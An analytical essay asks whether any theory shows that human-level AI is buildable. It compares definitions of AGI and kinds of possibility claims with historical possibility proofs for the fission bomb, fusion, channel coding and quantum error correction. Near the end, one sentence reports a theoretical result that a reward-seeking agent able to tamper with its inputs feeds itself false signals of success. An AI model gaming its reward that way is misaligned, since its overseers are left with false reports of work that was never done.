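# Is there a theory showing that human-level machine intelligence can be built?

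## What does it mean to call human-level machine intelligence achievable?

A machine has human-level intelligence if it can do the full range of intellectual work people do, about as well as they do it. Most people in the field call this artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Several companies have made it their goal, and some of their leaders have estimated the odds of achieving it. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told an audience at Davos that there was a 50% chance of AGI within the decade (Fortune, 2026).

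Critics of forecasts of human-level machine intelligence complain that nobody has presented a theory of how to build it. They say the forecasters talk at length about a world with intelligent machines but very little about the engineering principles for building them. The usual reply is that no law of physics forbids such machines.

Both statements can be true, because the complaint is about what people know how to do and the reply is about what nature permits. The physicist David Deutsch holds versions of both. In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, he argued that AGI must be possible because a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate any physical object, including a brain, in as much detail as one likes. In the same essay he wrote that the field had made no progress at all in six decades, and that no one in 2012 was better at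 programming an AGI than Alan Turing would have been. Many people would now dispute the second claim, but it is consistent with the first. Deutsch and Siskin write in *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* that AGI is inevitable, very hard, and shows no sign of being imminent.

Much of the quarrel persists because "achievable" covers several different claims, and because the two sides often have different machines in mind.

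### Which machine?

Proving that AGI can be built requires defining it. Published definitions differ so much that a proof under one would often not hold under another.

The most abstract definition comes from two AI researchers, Legg and Hutter (2007). In *Universal Intelligence*, they collected psychologists' definitions of human intelligence and summarized them in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." In their mathematical version, an agent and an environment take turns sending each other signals. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent's goal is to collect reward. An agent is any rule that uses the history so far to assign a probability to each possible next action, so a person pushing buttons on a keyboard counts as one.

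Even scoring an agent by the reward it collects requires deciding how much a late reward is worth. Legg and Hutter imagine one agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, and another that explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the first leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 it trails by 900 to 936. The standard solution shrinks each reward by a constant factor per round of delay. A factor of 0.95 makes the agent look only about 20 rounds ahead, and Legg and Hutter object that for every such horizon some task needs a longer one. They also need weights for adding up results from different environments, because how general an agent looks depends on the tasks one chooses. They base these weights on Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective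 on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that appeal.

A theory of machine intelligence in this sense would have to show how well some buildable agent performs across an enormous class of environments, most of which no person has ever encountered, and establish where people fall on the same scale. Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute measure, unlike IQ, which ranks a person against a population, so their definition doesn't specify a human level.

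OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". People still quote this definition, although the principles that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in 2026 put less weight on AGI, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). A theory showing that such systems can be built would have to cover the economy as well as the machine. It would need to settle which work counts and whether "most" refers to tasks, hours or wages, since the definition specifies neither. It would also have to show that the machine can work without supervision and do better than people, not just as well. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) describes a still more commercial test from a leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, which is whether the system could generate $100 billion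 in profit. That test is precise, but proving that some machine will meet it would mostly involve proving claims about markets.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most concrete definition, which is based on psychology. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built from a century of statistical work on test scores. The ten abilities, which include reasoning, working memory, visual processing and speed, each count for 10% of the total, and a system that scores 100% is an AGI. The definition excludes physical skills and specialised professional know-how, as its target is human-level AI and not "economy-level" AI. The paper gives GPT-4, from 2023, a score of 27% and GPT-5,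 from 2025, a score of 57%, with 0% for storing new long-term memories. Newer systems have since overtaken both.

With this definition, a theory would have a finite list of things to derive, though some details remain unsettled. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that Hendrycks and colleagues do not state whether performance under a person's prompting is enough, which matters a good deal if the machine is supposed to replace the person. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recomputes the total with other ways of averaging, on the ground that a severe deficit in one faculty usually impairs a human being as a whole. A zero for memory lowers a plain average by ten points, but it reduces a geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, to zero. The choice of average affects how far away AGI seems to be but not the target itself,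 because a system with full marks on all ten abilities scores 100% under either method.

Others set the bar higher or lower than that. Hassabis, talking with Manyika in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), requires all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. He proposes training a system on what people knew in 1910 to see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915, a test almost no well-educated adult would pass. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* requires only an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer, and explicitly excludes most actual jobs.

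Some critics doubt that any list of performances is enough to define human-level intelligence. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argue that the economic and benchmark definitions abandon the generality that the term originally stood for, and that very different processes can produce the same output. They cite a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without, even when the photographs were new to them. They say this does not show that the pigeons could reason flexibly about anything else. If they are right, a theory has to derive something about the machine's inner workings as well as its results. The broad definition at the start, doing the full range of intellectual work about as well as people do, concerns only performance. That seems the right choice for asking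 what can be built, though success on a fixed set of familiar tests would not satisfy the "full range" requirement.

### Four claims

Even after we specify which machine we mean, "it is achievable" can mean at least four things. A phone that runs for a month on one charge illustrates the differences.

The description contains no contradiction, so the phone is *logically possible*. This is a weak standard, because a phone that ran forever on no energy would also meet it.

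Only the second phone would violate the conservation of energy. A typical phone uses very roughly 15 watt-hours a day, or 450 a month, and 40 grams of petrol contain about as much energy as it uses in a month. Even if much of that energy were lost in conversion, a pocket-sized phone could carry enough for a month. The first phone is therefore *physically possible*, meaning that the laws of nature permit it, whatever it would cost and whether or not anyone knows how to build it.

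Something is *feasible* if it can be attained by known methods, with resources that someone could actually assemble. The lithium-ion cells now on the market store about 250 watt-hours per kilogram, so enough cells to run a phone for a month would weigh nearly two kilograms. A phone wired to a battery of that weight is therefore feasible today, but a pocket-sized phone that runs for a month is not, at least with these cells.

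The last claim is that the thing is *likely by a given date*. Feasibility doesn't establish this, because many feasible things are never built. The pocket version depends on what chemists find and when, and the brick is held back by lack of demand, since hardly anybody wants one.

Each of the four claims includes the ones below it, except for the forecast at the top. A forecast can count on methods that nobody has yet, so AGI can be likely by 2035 without being feasible now. Hassabis's 50% is a forecast of this kind. He told the Davos audience that AGI would not come from models built exactly like today's, and he told Manyika that he would not be surprised if a few more breakthroughs were needed. He thinks AGI is physically possible and fairly likely within the decade, but he does not claim that known methods are enough. Deutsch accepts that AGI is physically possible but saw no sign that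 the other claims were true.

On this reading, the complaint that there is no theory concerns whether building the machine is feasible, and therefore when it might be built. The reply that the laws of physics allow such a machine concerns whether it is physically possible. The reply is therefore not enough to defend a forecast, nor is the complaint enough to show that the machine is impossible.

### Five grounds for believing it

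What would entitle someone to one of these claims? There are five common grounds, and they support very different things.

| Ground | Logically possible | Physically possible | Feasible | Likely by a date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivation from a tested theory | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the conditions are affordable | Not alone |
| Existence proof | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Demonstration | Yes | Yes | Yes, at the price paid | Only for cost and spread |
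| Extrapolation | Assumes it | Assumes it | Not alone | Yes, if the trend holds |
| Absence of a known barrier | Leaves it open | Leaves it open | No | No |

The critics are asking for a *derivation*, meaning an enabling theory which implies that anyone who meets certain conditions gets the capability. The theory has to pass five tests, which concern its target, premises, conditions, quantities and openness to refutation. The arithmetic about the phone is a small example. People have measured how much energy a phone uses and how much a cell stores, and it follows from these measurements that a two-kilogram battery is enough, without anyone having to build one. A derivation doesn't give a date, because it doesn't show whether anyone will try to meet the conditions.

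An *existence proof* of a capability is something that already has it. Hassabis calls the human brain the only known existence proof of general intelligence. It is strong evidence because whatever exists must be physically possible. But it provides no method, and concluding that a machine could also have general intelligence requires the further premise that nothing essential depends on being alive or having evolved. The strength of this evidence also depends on the definition. An educated adult is an existence proof for the standard that Hendrycks and colleagues set. OpenAI's definition requires outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, which no single person does, so the brain is at best suggestive for that definition. One has to add an argument that a machine could combine the skills of many people or work faster than they do.

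*Demonstration* means building the thing. This proves that it can be built at the price the builders paid, so a forecaster only has to ask how cheap it will get and how widely it will spread. A demonstration still needs an agreed target, so an announcement that AGI is here shows little unless it comes with a test. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, nor OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, named a test when they made such claims in September 2026.

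*Extrapolation* projects a measured trend beyond the data without deriving why it should continue. It is the only one of the five that gives dates directly, which probably explains its popularity. If batteries store 5% more energy per kilogram each year, a pocket phone that needs about thirty times the energy it carries now would have it in about seventy years. But that would require a cell that stores around 7,500 watt-hours per kilogram, far more than the materials in a lithium-ion cell can hold. The trend would have to stop, or continue with some other chemistry, well before the forecast date, and the trend data alone would not have shown this.

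### Possible for all we know

The remaining ground, which the usual reply relies on, is the *absence of a known barrier*. If nobody knows that human-level machine intelligence is impossible, it does not follow that somebody knows it is possible, though the two claims are easy to confuse.

Something can be "possible for all we know" and still be logically impossible. An example from mathematics comes up in Hassabis's conversation with Manyika. Given a map of cities and a limit on distance, is there a route that visits every city and stays within the limit? A computer can check a proposed route quickly, meaning in a time that grows only as some fixed power of the number of cities. Nobody knows a method that finds such a route quickly in every case, and nobody has proved that no such method exists. Whether one exists is the open question of whether P equals NP, so a fast method is possible for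 all we know. Hassabis told Manyika that he suspects P does not equal NP. If he is right, a fast method was never logically possible, even though it was true to call it "possible for all we know", because that phrase describes only the state of mathematicians' knowledge.

The absence of a known barrier can be evidence that something is achievable. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely we would have been to find a barrier by now if one existed. For the fast route-finder, the evidence is weak because proofs of such barriers are notoriously hard to find. For the phone, it is strong because the chemistry of energy storage is well understood, and an objection in principle would have surfaced long ago.

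Machine intelligence looks closer to the first case. Legg and Hutter began their paper by saying that nobody really knows what intelligence is. Without an account of it, it is hard to say what an obstacle would look like or whether anyone would have recognised one. The missing theory therefore weakens the optimist's reply as well as the forecast. Deutsch avoids this weakness by making the stronger claim that the known laws of physics imply that a computer can do what a brain does. That would make AGI known to be possible, but the conclusion is derived from premises that must themselves be well supported.

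## What does a theory look like that shows a capability is possible?

Physicists and engineers have sometimes worked out that a technology was possible before anyone had built it. They did so for the atomic bomb, fusion power, near-perfect communication over noisy lines and quantum computers. The bomb and the communication systems now exist, but nobody has built a fusion power station or a large quantum computer, so a lot of work can remain even when the theory is sound.

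### The fission bomb

In September 1933, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron the year before. A neutron has no electric charge, so an atom's nucleus does not repel it. Szilard saw that if some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough lump of it could sustain a chain reaction, and perhaps explode. He did not know of an element that did this, but he suspected beryllium, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history page.

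Szilard applied for a patent anyway, in 1934. The historian Alex Wellerstein went through it on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog and found a good idea mixed with confused ones. In one scheme, carbon and beryllium would pass neutrons back and forth, some of them in bound pairs that no one had ever observed, which would keep a single chain going but not multiply it. In another, beryllium would turn one neutron into two, which does multiply the chain, but Wellerstein calculates that this reaction uses up energy instead of releasing it. He thinks it was reasonable to regard Szilard as something of a crank until fission was discovered. That seems fair, because although Szilard's conditional claim was correct, he had no evidence that anything met its condition.

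Szilard eventually gave up too. In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, he describes testing indium, finding nothing, and writing to the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he couldn't make the process work. He dated the letter 21 December 1938. That month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Barium has roughly half the atomic number of uranium, so the nucleus had apparently split. Szilard heard the news in January and reinstated his patent by telegram.

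Fission could sustain a chain reaction only if it released neutrons, and at the start of 1939 nobody knew whether it did. Enrico Fermi put the chance at 10%. Szilard borrowed $2,000, rented a gram of radium to make a neutron source, and saw the neutrons on 3 March after one afternoon's work with Walter Zinn at Columbia University. In Paris, Frédéric Joliot's team had measured 3.5 neutrons per fission by April, according to *Between Pacifism and Nuclear Energy (1930-1955)* (2007). The modern figure is about 2.5.

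Szilard, Fermi and others quickly recognised that a chain reaction needs more than one new neutron per fission on average, as the review *Nuclear fission* (2026) recounts. Enough of those neutrons must also cause another fission instead of escaping or being absorbed by other nuclei. If a fission releases ν neutrons on average, and a fraction P of them cause another fission, then each generation of fissions is k = νP times as large as the one before. The chain grows only if k is greater than 1.

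Small differences in k compound over generations. If k is 0.9, a million fissions fall to about 200 after 80 generations. If k is 2, a single fission grows to about 1.2 × 10²⁴ over the same number of generations, which is roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most easily. At 200 million electronvolts per fission, that many fissions would release as much energy as about nine thousand tons of TNT. The 80 generations would take around a millionth of a second.

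It was easy to get P wrong. Fermi, Szilard and Herbert Anderson tested uranium in water, which slows neutrons and makes them more likely to cause fission. They found that the uranium gave off more neutrons than it absorbed, and according to Szilard's reminiscences, they concluded that the mixture would sustain a chain reaction. The physicist George Placzek then told them they were wrong. The hydrogen in the water absorbed too many neutrons, and with less water, the uranium would absorb more neutrons without splitting. *An Early History of Heavy Water* reports that the Paris group also had trouble with hydrogen absorbing neutrons.

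Frisch and Peierls (1940) argued in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* that an atomic bomb was possible. They considered nearly pure uranium-235. Ordinary uranium contains only 0.7% uranium-235, and the rest is mostly uranium-238, which absorbs neutrons. Without the uranium-238, a neutron would almost always cause a fission unless it escaped through the surface first.

The outcome then depends on size, because a sphere produces neutrons throughout its volume and loses them through its surface. As the sphere grows, its volume increases faster than its surface, so if ν is greater than 1 and few neutrons disappear inside, production must equal loss at some radius. Frisch and Peierls took ν to be 2.3 and estimated that a neutron would travel an average of 2.6 centimetres before causing a fission. They calculated a critical radius of 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 centimetres, which corresponds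 to 600 grams of metal.

The true critical mass is 46 kilograms, about 77 times Frisch and Peierls's estimate. Chadwick explains in *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021) that their main mistake was in the fission cross-section, the effective target area that a nucleus presents to a neutron. They used 10 barns, but the correct value is about 1.2 (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (2026) adds that their figure was twenty times the one physicists already had in 1940, and that they also ignored scattering, in which a neutron bounces off a nucleus without splitting it.

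These errors partly offset each other. A cross-section eight times too large makes the radius eight times too small, and since mass goes with the cube of the radius, the mass would be out by a factor of more than 500. But scattering makes a neutron zigzag and so keeps it inside for longer. Leaving it out pushed the estimate back up. The formula that physicists at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, used from 1943 includes both effects:

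r = (π/√3) × √(a × b / (ν − 1)) × f

Here *a* is the average distance a neutron travels before causing a fission, *b* is the shorter distance it travels before any collision that matters, and *f* corrects for the error in treating neutrons as a diffusing gas. Using modern measurements, Chadwick gets 55 kilograms from this formula, compared with 46 from a full computer simulation.

The conclusion held despite the inaccurate cross-section because the existence of a critical size depended on ν being greater than 1 and on few neutrons disappearing inside, and Frisch and Peierls were right about both. The cross-section affected only how large the critical size was. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) finds their analysis fundamentally sound, even though their critical mass was far too low.

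I would not be quite as generous about feasibility, if the memorandum's own figures are the guide.

Frisch and Peierls estimated that 100,000 separating tubes could produce 100 grams of uranium-235 a day. At that rate 600 grams would take six days, and 46 kilograms would take well over a year, which was still acceptable for a war project. They were partly lucky here, because if the true cross-section had been another ten times smaller, the critical mass would have been several tonnes, and a bomb would have been physically possible but not feasible.

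The estimate of the critical mass soon rested on measurements rather than luck. By the summer of 1941, a British committee estimated it at 9 kilograms, or 43 on pessimistic assumptions. James Chadwick told American visitors there was a 99% chance that pure uranium-235 would react explosively. According to Chadwick's history, an American committee called the prediction "as sure as any untried prediction based upon theory and experiment can be", and the two committees' reports helped launch the Manhattan Project.

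The physicists also knew what could still prove them wrong. According to the Los Alamos project history *Technical Review to August 1944*, nobody had measured by April 1943 how many neutrons a fission releases when a fast neutron causes it, as it would in a bomb. The number might have been lower than they assumed. The time between fissions might also have been longer, in which case the metal would blow itself apart before much of it had reacted. They thought both very unlikely, and the bombs of 1945 showed they were right.

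### Fusion power

Fusion has had a clear target since 1955, when the British engineer John Lawson worked out how hot and dense a fuel has to be, and for how long, to yield useful power. The usual fuel is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. It is heated until it becomes a plasma, a gas whose electrons have come loose from their atoms. When a deuterium nucleus fuses with a tritium nucleus, the reaction releases 17.6 million electronvolts. A neutron carries away most of this energy. A helium nucleus carries the other 3.5 million and, in a machine that confines the plasma with magnetic fields, stays in the plasma and heats it. In the modern version of Lawson's criterion, the plasma ignites when the helium nuclei heat it at least as fast as it loses heat.

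The heating grows with the square of the density, because each reaction takes two nuclei. The plasma loses heat at a rate equal to its heat content divided by its confinement time, which is roughly how long it would take to cool if the heating stopped. For the heating to match this loss, density multiplied by confinement time must reach a minimum that depends on the temperature. At about 170 million degrees, a plasma with 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, which is hundreds of thousands of times thinner than air, needs a confinement time of about two seconds.

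Nobody seriously disputes Lawson's condition, since it follows from measured reaction rates and the conservation of energy. Stars and hydrogen bombs show that fusion can release large amounts of energy. But Lawson's condition describes a state of the plasma, and physicists had no comparable theory of how to get a plasma into that state. Hot plasma is turbulent, and they learned about many of its leaks from the machines they built. For fission, the condition was having enough of a metal, which a factory can make.

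It took 67 years to reach ignition in a laboratory. On 5 December 2022, the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a fuel capsule and got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy back. It satisfied the criterion in another way, by crushing the fuel to an enormous density for less than a billionth of a second. But the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid, and even the 8.6 megajoules the facility got from a shot in April 2025 is only about 3% of that.

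As of 2026, no fusion plant delivers more electricity than it uses. ITER, the international reactor under construction in France, is not scheduled to run on deuterium and tritium until 2039. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company, was still assembling its much smaller SPARC machine at the start of 2026 and hoped to switch it on in 2027. Anyone can use Lawson's criterion to check how close these machines come to meeting it, but not to predict when they will be ready.

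### A noisy line

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, published the clearest example of a possibility proof in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). A noisy line might carry one bit at a time, a 0 or a 1, and flip 11% of them at random. If the sender transmits each bit three times and the receiver takes a majority vote, the error rate falls to about 3.4%, but the line then carries only a third of a bit per use. More repetition reduces errors further but also slows the line, so reaching near-perfect accuracy this way requires a rate near zero.

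Shannon proved that it doesn't. A line that flips a fraction p of its bits has a capacity of 1 − H(p) bits per use, where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

For p = 0.11, H is almost exactly 0.5, so the line can carry half a bit per use. A long enough code can make errors as rare as one likes at any rate below that, but no code can do so at a higher rate.

Suppose the sender uses the line 1,000 times for each message, sending one bit each time. About 110 of the bits will flip, and there are roughly 2^500 ways for that to happen, so each message can arrive as any of about 2^500 strings. There are 2^1000 possible strings, which leaves room for about 2^500 messages whose sets of likely received strings hardly overlap. Choosing among 2^500 messages takes 500 bits, so 1,000 uses of the line carry about 500 bits.

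To show that the messages can be arranged with so little overlap, Shannon imagined picking all the coded messages at random and calculated the error rate averaged over every possible pick. For long codes with rates just below capacity, that average is tiny. At least one code must do as well as the average, so a good code exists.

However, he had not found a code that anybody could use. To decode a random code, the receiver might have to compare the arriving string with some 2^500 candidates, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. For 45 years engineers knew that good codes existed, and exactly how good they could be, but had no practical codes close to the limit for general use. That changed in 1993, when Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima presented turbo codes. Others then rediscovered a family of codes that Robert Gallager had invented in the early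 1960s, when computers were too slow to make much use of them.

### Quantum computers

A quantum computer needs something like Shannon's result even more. It stores information in qubits, which can hold a combination of 0 and 1, and it makes the contributions to wrong answers cancel out. If it worked at scale, it could simulate molecules and break much of today's cryptography. But stray disturbances spoil the combinations, and for a while it looked as if errors would always ruin a long calculation. The physicist John Preskill recalls in Quantum Frontiers' *Quantum computing in the second quantum century* (2025) that by late 1996 theorists had firmly established what is called the threshold theorem, which shows that a noisy quantum computer can efficiently simulate a perfect one as long as the noise isn't too strong or too strongly correlated.

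Its simplest version assumes that each operation goes wrong with probability p. The machine spreads each qubit's information over a group of qubits and keeps checking the group to repair any single fault. The encoded operation then fails only if two faults occur together. If this can happen at c pairs of places, the chance of failure is about cp². This is lower than p when p is below 1/c, which is the threshold, t.

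One level of encoding therefore replaces p with p²/t. Encoding the encoded qubits again repeats the improvement, and after k levels the error rate is

t(p/t)^(2^k)

With p = 0.001, t = 0.01 and k = 3, this is 0.01 × 0.1⁸, or 10⁻¹⁰, which is one failure in ten billion operations. A fourth level brings it to 10⁻¹⁸. The number of qubits grows much more slowly than the error rate falls. If each level uses seven qubits in place of one, as in a standard code, three levels take 343 qubits, plus extra qubits for checking. Above the threshold, the same procedure makes errors more frequent. An error rate of 0.02 becomes 0.04 after one level and keeps rising with each further level.

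Google tested this in 2024 with a surface code, which spreads one encoded qubit over a larger and larger grid instead of nesting codes inside codes, but also works only below a threshold. *Quantum Computing* (Aaronson, 2024) reports that with about 100 physical qubits, the encoded qubit lasted roughly twice as long as the physical ones. It also lasted longer as the researchers enlarged the code, whereas above the threshold a larger code would have made it fail sooner.

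Progress since then has been quick. By the end of 2025, several kinds of hardware had two-qubit operations that worked more than 99.9% of the time. Preskill's keynote mentions simulations that used over 4,000 such operations to model electrons in a material, and reports that the estimated number of physical qubits needed for an important code-breaking calculation had dropped from 20 million to under a million. In July 2026, Aaronson argued in *NISQ and quantum supremacy did not fail* that experiments on about 100 qubits were clearly beyond what existing classical computers could easily simulate. But the machines still had little commercial value, and the most useful applications need billions or trillions of operations.

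The critics mostly accept the theorem as mathematics and attack its assumptions about noise. In a late 2012 paper, the physicist M. I. Dyakonov objected that no one can control a continuous quantity perfectly, so even the physical meanings of 0 and 1 will drift. Aaronson, in *Happy New Year! My response to M. I. Dyakonov*, replied that small drift is just another kind of noise, which error correction can handle. Preskill, who joined the discussion, was more sympathetic. He agreed that theorists should do more to connect the assumptions to realistic noise, and cited two papers in which he had begun to do this.

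Dyakonov also mocked quantum computing by comparing it to a man who promises to teach a donkey to read and could point out that no theorem forbids it. This is a fair criticism of people who rely on the absence of a known barrier, but theorists have also derived an error rate below which quantum computers should work. Dyakonov predicted that the field was nearing its end because big scientific bubbles typically last twenty years, but that prediction now looks wrong.

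The mathematician Gil Kalai raises a more interesting objection in a comment on *The different forms of quantum computing skepticism*, an essay by the computer scientist Boaz Barak on the blog Windows on Theory. Suppose a good error-correcting code needs around 400 qubits. Engineers who could build 400 qubits of the required quality could already outperform ordinary computers without any error correction. But Kalai doubts that a noisy machine without error correction could do this, because it is a very primitive computer. If he is right, engineers can't make the components the theorem needs.

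Barak objected that some of Kalai's predictions involve noise that increases with the number of qubits, as if the noise depended on whether distant objects belonged to the same computer. Kalai disputes that reading. Experiments have since challenged his view more strongly than Barak's argument did. Aaronson points out that as random circuits use more qubits, their accuracy falls at the rate expected if errors occur independently, as the theory assumes. And if those circuits do outperform ordinary computers, they do so without error correction, which Kalai doubted was possible.

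Craig Gidney, who works on quantum computing at Google, cautioned in a comment on a later post of Aaronson's that today's ordinary errors are common enough to hide rarer and worse ones. He won't consider Kalai refuted until encoded operations fail only about once in 10¹², though he gives this a better than 90% chance of happening before 2030. The philosopher Amit Hagar argued to Aaronson in 2026 that the theorem's noise conditions must be checked and not assumed. Hagar seems right about the logic, since quantum mechanics alone doesn't guarantee that a particular machine's noise is mild, but the evidence so far favours the theorem's supporters.

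None of this theory gives a date for a useful quantum computer. At the end of 2025, Aaronson wrote in *More on whether useful quantum computing is “imminent”* that he had said for a quarter of a century that he was very confident in the basic theory but didn't know how many years it would take to realise it. He had become more willing to take company roadmaps for 2028 or 2029 seriously because of hardware results, not theory. He has also contrasted the field with AI, where he thinks practice is far ahead of theory.

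### The five tests

There is no official standard for theories of this kind. The five tests below come from these four cases, and someone starting from other cases might divide them up differently.

1. **It states the target in terms it can derive.** Frisch and Peierls derived a growing number of neutrons and a release of energy. They could not have derived "a weapon that wins the war". Shannon likewise set aside what messages mean and dealt only with how many bits arrive correctly.

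2. **It rests on independently tested premises.** By 1940 several laboratories had detected the neutrons from fission, whether or not anyone could build a bomb. Szilard's patent of 1934 relied on particles and reactions that nobody had seen. A theorem needs tested premises too, once someone applies it to a real device, because the device's noise has to be of the right kind.

3. **It gives sufficient conditions.** Anyone who meets them gets the capability. Fermi and Szilard's uranium and water met a necessary condition, more neutrons out than in, and still would not have sustained a chain reaction.

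4. **It puts those conditions in measurable quantities.** These may be kilograms, seconds or error rates. The estimates can be badly wrong at first, as Frisch and Peierls's was, but others can then measure the quantity and correct them. That took about a year.

5. **It specifies what would refute it.** If fast fission had released too few neutrons, or if Google's larger codes had kept performing worse even with error rates below the supposed threshold, the theorists would have had to give something up. Their rivals can take the same risk. A theory called Rational Quantum Mechanics implies that the exponential advantage of algorithms such as the main code-breaking one will stop growing by 1,000 perfect qubits, and its proponents think experiments could test this within five years.

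Even when a theory passes all five, people still have to pay for the conditions it requires and learn how to create them. Fusion stalled at this stage. The wait therefore varies. The bomb took five years from the memorandum, practical codes took 45 from Shannon's theorem, and large quantum computers still don't exist thirty years after the corresponding theorem. The theory has held up so far in all these cases, so we can't use them to estimate how often a theory that looked this good later failed.

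### Two general approaches

David Deutsch's constructor theory, which he set out in 2013 and has developed with the physicist Chiara Marletto, precisely defines the word "possible". A constructor is anything that can cause a transformation and still be able to cause it again, such as a catalyst or a factory. A task is possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately a constructor could perform it or how well the constructor could keep its ability to repeat it. A bomb destroys itself, so it is not a constructor of explosions, but a factory that makes bombs could be part of one.

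Shannon's theorem and the threshold theorem fit this definition because they show that errors can be made as rare as one likes, though not that they can be eliminated. But the definition leaves out the resources a task requires, and it can't be used to find out whether a given task is possible. That takes a theory of the particular case.

The engineer Eric Drexler uses the term "exploratory engineering" for developing such theories before anyone can build the machines they describe. In *Nanosystems* (1992), he applied the method to machines with molecular parts that nobody knew how to assemble. An exploratory engineer uses only well-tested science and leaves wide safety margins, since there is no prototype to reveal mistakes. The aim is to show that some machine can do at least this much, even if later engineers choose a different design. Frisch and Peierls were wrong by a factor of 77, which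 suggests that the margins may have to be very wide. Drexler's conclusions were disputed despite his wide margins. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that Drexler's molecular assemblers could not work, and the two never agreed.

Luke Muehlhauser and Bill Hibbard proposed extending this approach to AI in *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* (2014). They wanted researchers to study machines far beyond those of the time by proving things about idealised agents, mainly to find out whether people could trust such machines. One result of this kind is that, under certain assumptions, a reward-seeking agent able to tamper with its own inputs will feed itself false signals of success instead of doing its job. This derivation is a useful warning, but it assumes a very capable agent and works out how it would behave, whereas an enabling theory would have to derive the capability.

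## How have technologies fared without such a theory?

Engineers have often built things before a theory showed they were possible, and have also spent centuries on machines that turned out to be impossible. People cite both kinds of example in arguments about machine intelligence, usually in simplified versions that tend to understate how much the people involved knew.

### Practice before theory

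By 1712, Thomas Newcomen had a steam engine pumping water out of a coal mine near Dudley, England. In 1824, Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of how much work an engine can get from heat. By then, Britain had used steam engines for over a century and had thousands of them.

Newcomen had some physics to work from. Experimenters in the 1600s had found that the atmosphere presses on each square metre with the weight of about ten tonnes. His engine filled a cylinder with steam and sprayed cold water into it. The steam condensed, leaving a partial vacuum, and the atmosphere pushed the piston down. Anyone who knew the size of the piston could estimate the force, but nobody could work out how much coal an engine had to burn.

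Newcomen's steam engine burned a lot of coal and turned less than 1% of the heat into useful work. It was still worth its cost at coal mines, where fuel cost almost nothing, so other people could improve it bit by bit. In 1765, James Watt realised that most of the steam went into reheating a cylinder that cold water had just chilled. He condensed the steam in a separate vessel and cut coal use by very roughly three quarters.

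Carnot showed that every heat engine has a ceiling, which depends only on two temperatures. In its modern form, the greatest possible efficiency is

1 − T_cold / T_hot

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. For steam at 100°C and a condenser at 30°C, that is 1 − 303/373, or about 19%. Engineers could now see that hotter steam was worth the trouble and that no arrangement of valves would get past the ceiling. They had not needed any of this to build an engine.

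Flight is a less clear case. The Wright brothers began with published figures and a standard formula, which calculated lift by multiplying the wing's area, the square of its airspeed, a coefficient that depends on its shape and angle, and a constant for air pressure. The accepted value of the constant was 0.005, in pounds, square feet and miles per hour. Their 1901 glider produced far less lift than they had calculated. They concluded that the constant was closer to 0.0033, so the accepted value overstated lift by about half. That autumn they built a wind tunnel and compared up to 200 small wing shapes to find their coefficients. The best published table of coefficients, by the German glider pilot Otto Lilienthal, was roughly right for his own wing but not for theirs.

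The new figures were good enough to design with. The Wright Flyer had 510 square feet of wing and weighed about 750 pounds with a pilot. At 30 miles per hour the formula gives a lift of 0.0033 × 510 × 900 × C, or about 1,500 pounds times C, so the wing needed a C of about 0.5, which a good wing could reach at a small angle. The brothers learned to steer over hundreds of glides in 1902 and flew under power on 17 December 1903.

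Airplanes flew before engineers could calculate a real wing's lift from the physics of air, which they could not do until Ludwig Prandtl's work during the First World War. But the five tests require tested premises, sufficient conditions and measurable quantities, not an explanation of why wings lift. By the end of 1902, the Wrights had come close to meeting these requirements for their own machine. They still needed a light enough engine, and they knew roughly how light it had to be.

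### A trend with half a theory

In 1965, Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year, and he projected that this would continue for another ten years. In 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years. He extrapolated the trend without deriving it from a theory.

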